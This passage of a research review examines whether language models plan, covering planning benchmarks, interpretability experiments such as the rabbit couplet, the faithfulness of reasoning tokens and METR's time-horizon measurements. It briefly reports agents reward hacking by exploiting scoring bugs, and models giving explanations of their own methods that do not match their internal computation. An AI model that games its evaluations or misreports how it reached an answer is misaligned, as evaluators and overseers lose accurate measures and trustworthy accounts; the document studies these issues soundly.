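Another way to locate a weakness is to ask the questions that a planning program has to answer while it works. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, wrote 1,040 such questions, covering eight skills in 13 planning domains. The model has to produce the answer itself instead of choosing from a list, and a program checks it. Apart from predicting an action's effects, no model without reasoning training scored above 65% on any of the eight skills. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, later gave the same questions to newer open models, of which the table includes Qwen3.5-27B:

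| Question | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this action change? | 78% | 77% | 89% | 76% |
| Which action brings the goal closer? | 55% | 36% | 80% | – |
| Where does this plan first break a rule? | 62% | 53% | 26% | 93% |
| Which fact can never become true? | 32% | 24% | 66% | 57% |
| Which fact must every plan make true on the way? | 29% | 20% | 56% | 54% |
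| Which actions are possible now? | 25% | 5% | 44% | 39% |
| Which action can never become possible? | 1% | 1% | 12% | 7% |

Some of these scores are misleadingly low. Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer, which is very little for a model trained to reason at length. That is probably why DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, the version without such training, on six of the eight skills. The marking was also strict. A list of possible actions scored zero if one was missing, and partial credit would have raised o1-preview's score from 44% to 57%. When o1-preview misidentified the step where a plan failed, it was off by one step 86% of the time, so miscounting was again much of the problem.

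A model can plan without being able to list the available actions, because a plan needs only one good action at a time, and o1-preview found an action that brought the goal closer in 80% of cases. A search program that relied on the model's lists would have a bigger problem, because it could miss the only route to the goal or try one that doesn't exist.

Huang and colleagues used a statistical method from educational testing to test whether the eight skills reflect one underlying ability. Two abilities fitted the answers better, and strength in one didn't make up for weakness in the other. The first covers what a particular action does and whether a particular sequence is legal, and it improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second covers what can happen anywhere in the space of possible states, and it hardly improved with either.

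To find out what was missing, they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct account of which facts could become true, and its score on unreachable facts rose from 57% to 70%. When they asked it to write a program to work this out, the score fell to 35%, mostly because the programs represented or searched the problem incorrectly. Whenever a program's results were correct, the model answered correctly. As in the corridors, the model could use the results of a search but often failed to set one up.

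The 11 models in this retest had at most 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models may behave differently. The apparent lack of progress in the second ability also depends partly on questions about actions that can never become possible, which are so hard that nearly every model scores close to zero.

### How a model can write a thousand steps and fail at eleven

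Models that fail these puzzles come from the same generation as models that wrote valid plans with hundreds of actions in the competition domains. The length of the plan turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty:

| Task | Steps | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add numbers in a given order | 2,176 | follow the plan supplied | GPT-5 succeeds at least 80% of the time |
| Ferry 100 pairs, four seats | about 200 | repeat one cycle | Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeds reliably |
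| Tower of Hanoi, eight disks | 255 | follow a known rule and track every disk | Gemini 2.5 Pro fails |
| Push a box along a corridor | over 30 | count the squares | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini mostly fail |
| 8-puzzle | 31 at most | search | GPT-5 solves 30% |
| Ferry five pairs, three seats | about 12 | search under tight rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly |

Repetition makes most of the very long plans possible. With a recipe such as unstack-and-rebuild, a model can settle on a strategy once and then apply it hundreds of times. Such a plan tests execution, which improved very quickly between 2024 and 2025. Models have also improved at search, but they can still fail at it in a plan of a dozen steps.

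The format of the prompt matters almost as much. A PDDL version of Sokoban names every square and states which squares are adjacent, while a model given a drawing made of "#" signs has to work out adjacency by counting characters. DeepSeek-R1 solved many of the competition tasks but could not reliably push one box down a long corridor. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the task and how the researchers presented it.

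Different token limits complicate comparisons between the studies. A cap of 1,000 tokens makes a reasoning model answer almost immediately, which in theory should hurt most on problems with many dependent steps. Limits of 32,768 or 64,000 tokens are much less restrictive, but some corridor attempts still reached them, usually because the model was repeating itself.

These puzzle scores probably understate what current models can do. The newest models in Apple's experiments date from early 2025, and the 8-puzzle and corridor studies included GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro later did clearly better than GPT-5 in the competition domains. Improvement appears uneven in the retest of ACPBench Hard, where Qwen3.5-27B found the first illegal step in 93% of faulty plans, far more than o1-preview or any other model in the original study, but still could not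 list the possible actions in most states.

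## Evidence from inside the model

Nobody can tell from a finished plan whether the model had already represented the end when it wrote the beginning. Researchers can check this directly by recording the numbers a network computes and changing them while it runs. So far they have mostly studied rhymes, grammar and short programs, where the thing planned is a single word.

### Reading activations and changing them

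At every token, each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as a word the model will write eight tokens later.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a transcoder or sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it".

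To find out which information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see how the output changes. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a concept in the activations and let the model continue writing. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy some of the activations from the first run into the same place in the second. If the second run's output then fits the first prompt, the copied activations contained the information that made the outputs differ.

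Decoding a future token from a model's activations is weak evidence of planning without an intervention. In Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that prints even numbers, a probe could learn to predict "12" from the activations at "6" even if the model only adds two to the last number each time.

Some researchers define planning as decodability. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, count a model as planning a paragraph if its activations contain information about the paragraph before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a complex enough probe might infer plans that aren't there.

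A probe can succeed by exploiting clues that have nothing to do with foresight. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode the path that a language model did not take in simple symbolic worlds. The probe was right on 2% of paired tests, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given only the text and the model's choice. Sion then noticed that a probe could identify the chosen path and infer the other by elimination. With that shortcut removed, decoding accuracy was 52.1%, not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. This result doesn't prove that the model ignored the alternative.

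### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Anthropic's study of its own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a 30-million-feature transcoder to study the model. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

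The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line of the couplet. Features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line had activated them. A model could also rhyme without planning, by writing plausible words and choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line, which is what the researchers had expected to find.

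When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as the end. "Like a starving" prepares the reader for an animal and would make no sense before "habit". The researchers traced the word "like" back through the network and found that the "rabbit" features had helped produce it by activating features for comparisons.

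The researchers could also make the model write towards a word they chose. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally ended the next line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In the carrot couplet, they tried the "green" intervention at each token in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

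The suppression result is better evidence of planning than the injections, because it shows that the model was relying on a word it had chosen itself. The injections show that the model can write towards a word someone else has supplied. Together they are strong evidence that this model planned this line.

It is much less clear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some of the plans. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published come from those successes.

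### Stricter tests on smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as doing latent planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to write that word later (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning).

In their simplest tasks, the models had to choose one word to fit what came next. They chose "a" or "an" before a word such as "accountant", "is" or "are" in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there…", and "el" or "la" before a Spanish noun. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Models smaller than that could often work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so arithmetic wasn't the cause of the error.

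Switching off the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them fivefold corrected many failures, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These changes had little effect on "a", which is the more common article and needs no special preparation.

The feature for a planned word such as "accountant" favours "an" mainly through intermediate features that select the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether it might instead favour "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. They amplified the planned word's feature while freezing all the others, and the benefit to "an" mostly disappeared.

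They then tried rhyming couplets, where the lead-in is a whole line:

| Ability | Where it appears in Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| Choose "an" to suit a later word | partly at 4 and 8 billion parameters, reliably at 14 billion |
| Carry a rhyme forward to the end of the next line | at 8 and 14 billion |
| Build the next line to suit the rhyme | not clearly at any size tested |

Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme as intended in up to about 40% of cases, a fair rate given that the unsteered model rhymed only about 60% of the time. Steering also changed the words in between, but those words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and asked the steered model to supply it again, it produced the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the altered one.

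The 14-billion-parameter model seemed to start most lines without a plan and look back for the rhyme near the end. In a few couplets, it planned a short phrase, such as writing "in the" to prepare for "night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at this size.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It wrote a good line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met their criteria for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last moment. Two models can therefore produce similar verse even if only one of them plans it.

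The same small model does plan when writing some programs. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short Python tasks that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and only improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the other 36. In one task, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens before the model wrote the number. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early, leaving out the instruction to use the second element, and the program failed its test.

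Planning didn't guarantee a good result. On a number-sequence task, the version of the model without instruction training had plans for both the right formula and a wrong one at the same time, and wrote the wrong one. Suppressing the wrong plan produced the correct answer. The same version solved 7 of the 13 planning tasks and all 11 improvised ones, so instruction training seems to help the model choose between plans more than it creates the ability to plan.

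### A plan, or a look back at the first line?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more generous conclusion in *What's the plan?*, finding planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, which needs no transcoder, averages a model's activations over first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracts the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiplies the difference by 1.5 and adds the result to the activations at a single token.

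After a first line ending in "brick", one model normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "pain", it tended to write "enduring sun and rain" instead. To test whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the gap. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Steering also changed the choice of "a" or "an" in answers to questions.

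These results conflict less with Hanna and Ameisen's than they appear to. Doing better than chance is easy, since a phrase such as "sun and" is enough to make "rain" likely. In the model that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, the parts that carry information about the rhyme mattered mainly towards the end of the line, which is also where Hanna and Ameisen found signs of local planning.

A more serious problem is that steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but only a few models responded strongly at the line break. Changing the activations at "brick" may simply alter the model's representation of what it has to rhyme with. A model could use that representation as it writes without having chosen an ending in advance.

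Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities more clearly. They used pairs of first lines with the same meaning but different rhymes, such as one ending in "bliss" and another in "joy". They copied activations from one run to the other and counted how often the model's rhyme changed to match. After a successful switch from "bliss" to "joy", for instance, the children in the poem "became a toy". The table gives the results when the researchers copied all layers at one position:

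| Model | Rhyme switches when they patch the last word | Rhyme switches when they patch the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In all three model families, probes could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and they did so better in larger models. Yet of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of that information. The other 13 kept relying on the last word of the first line. Probe results alone would have suggested that several of those 13 had a plan at the line break, even though it had almost no effect on what they wrote.

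In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves to the line break about halfway through the network. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that copy information between positions. Size alone can't explain the transfer, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and doesn't make it. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance.

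Even Gemma-3-27B's result is weaker evidence of planning than Claude's rabbit couplet. The patching test scored only the final rhyme, so Gemma might be storing a sound at the line break without having chosen a word. Claude wrote different lines for "rabbit" and "habit", which share a rhyme, and this suggests it had chosen a specific word.

### Does a model decide before it reasons?

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so its plan might be in that text rather than in its activations. But the model might settle on an answer at the start and then write reasoning to fit it.

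In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to look for the final answer in a model's activations throughout its written reasoning. They tested 12 kinds of task on Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the tasks. One task was to say whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. In the smaller model, the probe did no better than guessing until the written count reached the last digit, when its accuracy jumped to over 90%. When the task was to say whether a route connects two points, the probe could detect the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

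A failed probe is weak evidence by itself, but here the models' behaviour agrees with it. On the counting and route tasks, the models did little better than chance when they had to answer without written reasoning. They didn't have the answer in advance and got it by writing out the steps. On easier questions, the activations contained a rough idea of the answer from the start.

However, models can make simple decisions before they reason. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that reasoning models encode the decision to use a tool before they write any reasoning about it, so the reasoning may only justify a choice already made. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe recovered an agent's next action 41.5% of the time before the agent had reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. For sequences of five or more actions, activations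 from before the reasoning were more informative than those from after it. The agent may start with a rough route and use its reasoning to settle the next step, though a probe can't show that the agent followed the route.

### Mazes solved with the wrong reasoning

Kambhampati's group, which ran the early Blocksworld tests, objects to treating reasoning tokens as a record of thought. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) points out that training usually rewards only the final answer, so the text before it need not be correct or even relevant. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, its developers presented this as a striking moment of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that people write "aha" in such places too, and the model learned from their text.

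Their main evidence comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, who trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included a record, or trace, of a standard search method called A*. This method repeatedly examines the square with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every line of the traces that the models wrote.

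The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but gave each maze the trace from a different one. The table shows how often each model found a valid path, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers:

| Training examples | Corridor mazes | After reinforcement learning | Cave-like mazes | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
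| Path only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Another maze's trace and correct path | 83.3% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models trained on mismatched traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did better than the models trained on correct traces. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

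Training on reasoning traces that don't match the problem can still help a model solve mazes, so a correct answer doesn't have to come from correct reasoning. It's less clear why these traces help. They may give the network extra positions in which to compute, or teach it something general about mazes. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and mismatched traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the mismatched share approached 100%, so consistency in the training examples also seems to matter.

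Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than its conclusions. On corridor mazes, 97.7% of the correct answers from the model trained on correct traces came with a completely valid trace, even though a single bad line made a trace invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues count anything below 100% against the link between traces and answers, a very demanding standard. Their point is stronger for mazes harder than those in training, where the figure fell to about half.

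The biggest uncertainty is whether the result carries over to commercial reasoning models. The maze models learned to imitate traces chosen for them, and training on mismatched traces did not encourage the models to use them. A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning generates its own text, and training reinforces whatever text tends to precede a correct answer. This favors text that helps the model reach the answer, whether or not it gives a human reader an accurate account of how the model did so.

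### What reasoning tokens do

Kambhampati and colleagues object to people reading reasoning tokens as an explanation, though they don't deny that the tokens improve answers. They report an experiment in which seeing a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

Models can misdescribe their own methods. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced how it did so. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. It gave this explanation after answering, and Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish such explanations from reasoning written before an answer.

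Reasoning text can help a model reach an answer even if it poorly explains how the model got there. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything from the reasoning except the numbers and symbols that record intermediate results, and accuracy changed little. The numbers seem to act as stored values, as the theoretical results on written steps would suggest, while the sentences around them are mostly unnecessary. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes a similar view, in which the tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, whatever the text appears to mean in English.

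Gemini 2.5 Pro's longer reasoning on obfuscated tasks also suggests that the reasoning text helps it solve them, but length alone is poor evidence. Valmeekam and colleagues found that maze models sometimes wrote until they reached their output limit even when the maze had no walls. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a common form of reinforcement learning can favour longer text whether or not it helps. It is more convincing that Qwen3-32B needed a larger token budget to score well on Mystery Blocksworld, because this links the amount of text to the result.

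A sensible-looking plan in a model's reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model followed it. Researchers could test a written plan as they tested the word "rabbit", by changing one step and checking whether the later actions change to match.

### From a rhyme to a project

Interventions have so far demonstrated plans that cover at most a line of verse or part of a line of code. The range is even shorter in ordinary prose, where Ma and Rui found that probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing common words would. Rhymes are unusual because the rhyme scheme determines roughly where the important word will fall and what it must sound like.

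Pochinkov and colleagues looked inside language models for plans of whole paragraphs at the break before each one. They decoded about as much from a model with 3 billion parameters as a reader would learn from the paragraph's first five tokens. Their best method for recovering the subject found at least a related topic in 76% of cases, but more than minimal detail in only 3%. They decoded outlines of whole documents less well. In another model, information about the next paragraph's topic was largely absent until the model reached the paragraph break.

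A software project can require an agent to keep to a goal through many thousands of tokens while the results of its own actions keep changing the situation. None of these experiments found an internal plan on that scale, but they don't rule one out, since the models were small or are now old, and the best current ones may plan further ahead. An agent doesn't need to hold a whole project in its activations, though, because it can write a list of tasks, reread it at each step and revise it when a test fails. The network then only has to plan the next short stretch.

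## Timed agent tasks and the time-horizon trend

Agents that keep written notes and act on test results now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR plots the length of task each new model can manage against the model's release date, and many forecasts of AI progress rely on this chart. Writing a large program takes many steps, so success on long tasks looks like evidence of planning.

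### How METR measures a time horizon

METR defines the length of a task as the time it takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

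The easiest tasks, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take people a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes an eight-hour task that involves rewriting parts of a program for a graphics chip so that it tests trading strategies faster. The hardest tasks in the suite METR used in early 2026 take people about 30 hours.

Each agent makes six separate attempts at every task, within a limit on tokens and time, and software scores the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

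p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 16 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 256 minutes | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 6% | 1 to 16 |

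Each time the task gets four times longer, the odds of success fall to a quarter. The curve with h = 64 minutes and b = 1 fits these numbers exactly, so the agent's 50% horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% horizon is 16 minutes. Real results are scattered, so METR uses the curve that fits them best. With a steeper curve, the two horizons would be closer together.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. People often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

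### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR published its first trend in March 2025. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of many models. The table gives the recalculated figures where they exist. The o1 figure is from Lee, and METR added the last two models later in 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
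| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to give |

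Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Recent growth has been faster, with a doubling time on the January suite of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

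METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), showed little sign of that slowdown. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR's update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that were more open-ended. Models remained weaker where success depended on judgment.

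METR needed longer tasks because its earlier suite had few tasks that the best models still failed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in that suite that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. To find the task length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The suite had so few longer tasks that the data could barely rule out a horizon of several days.

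A single task can substantially change the estimate of a long time horizon. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, before correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed that figure to 8 hours or 20. Longer tasks are also expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to do it.

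Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress between GPT-4 and o1 look less impressive, but it can't explain the rapid growth after o1, because those horizons are all above 30 minutes.

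### A constant chance of failure

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a very simple model of these results. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If λ is the rate of fatal mistakes, the chance of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = e^(−λt)

This chance is 50% when t = ln 2 / λ, and 80% when t = ln 1.25 / λ. Dividing one by the other removes λ:

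80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 1.25 / ln 2 = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32

Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, however good the agent is. The model is the compounding-errors formula from LeCun's argument, with minutes of human work in place of tokens.

The measured ratios are lower:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
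| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 70 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | 0.25 at most |

The first three rows use METR's original suite, so their 50% horizons differ from those given earlier. The o3 and GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the Opus 4.5 figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

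Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved. The next table compares Ord's model with a logistic curve that passes through both of Opus 4.6's horizons:

| Task length | Success predicted by Ord's model | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
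| 48 hours | 6% | 30% |

Opus 4.6 fails more short tasks than Ord's model predicts from its 12-hour horizon. The logistic curve also predicts a much higher success rate on very long tasks than Ord's model does, but METR's suite had almost no tasks long enough to test this.

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but its 50% horizon is 2 hours on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 8.3 hours and its 80% horizon about 1.4 hours, a ratio of only 0.17. METR has direct evidence of such variation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would be spread more evenly, so consistent failure on particular tasks suggests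 that the agent lacks something those tasks require, perhaps knowledge or a workable approach.

Faulty tasks would have a similar effect. If Ord's model were right but a tenth of the tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, the ratio would fall from 0.32 to 0.20, because those tasks would account for half of the 20% that an agent can fail at the 80% level.

Recovery from mistakes could also widen the gap. An agent that notices and repairs its errors may be less likely to fail late in a task than at the start, when it can choose a bad approach. Its success rate would then fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies. This explanation would be the most interesting for planning, but we can't distinguish it from the others using the ratio alone. We would need a record of when each attempt went wrong.

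### Disputed timings and unrealistic tasks

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart, largely because of how METR timed people. Most of the original suite's tasks came from the HCAST collection. METR used 286 successful human attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and recruited the testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It also paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work.

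METR offered bonuses to counter that incentive. The largest went to the fastest person on each task and equalled the hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task. But someone who took twice the average time would be guaranteed the same amount in extra wages. Witkin's criticism of the pay is therefore reasonable, although nobody has shown that the testers deliberately worked slowly.

The timings for the longest tasks are even less reliable. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR also thinks its timings probably overstate how long an expert would take at work, because its testers start without the background knowledge that someone on the job would have. It compares the testers to new hires or freelance contractors.

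These problems affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so that omission understates the models' horizons. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, but this possible bias remains untested.

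Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. Software can score them, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its original tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness", and no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Real work seems to be harder in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026.

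Some models may also have seen solutions to the tasks, which they could recall instead of planning. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the original suite. Of these, 11 (about a third) had public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore have raised its model's time horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at long projects in general.

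### Reliability, tools and cheating

Mythos Preview's result in May 2026 alarmed many people online. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart counts a model as able to do a task when it succeeds only half the time. He regards unreliability as the main weakness of these systems, and a 50% horizon is a poor measure of how often a model can be trusted.

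METR reports 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate over the long run. It doesn't report 99% horizons because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Estimates at that level also depend heavily on the assumptions used. For Opus 4.6, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while the logistic curve gives about 20 seconds. Marcus is therefore right that the chart shows very little about near-perfect reliability.

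How reliable a planner needs to be depends on the consequences of failure. A 50% success rate is very useful if a programmer can check the result quickly and throw away bad attempts, but it would be terrible for an agent with permission to delete records.

Marcus also thinks that much of the recent progress probably came from conventional software around the model, such as programs that run code or check results. METR's January figures provide a partial test, because it ran five models on the original tasks in two different harnesses:

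| Model | 50% horizon, older harness | 50% horizon, newer harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 6 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

Switching the harness, the software around the model, changed the time horizons by about a third at most, and some of that was noise. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than 30 times GPT-4o's in either harness, so the harness can't explain most of that difference. But both harnesses let the models use tools, so the comparison doesn't show how well any of them would do without tools. Newer models may have improved largely by learning to use tools well. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know what an agent can do, but it makes the horizon poor evidence of what the network can plan unaided.

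Agents sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. In May 2026, it reported that reviewers had judged that some successes on long tasks were illegitimate. Since a single task could move Opus 4.6's time horizon by hours, a few such decisions can change the estimate substantially. METR had already removed 15 tasks in January and revised another 53, mostly because they were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored.

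### What a long horizon says about planning

METR does not count a job as a long task if it consists of many separate short ones. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

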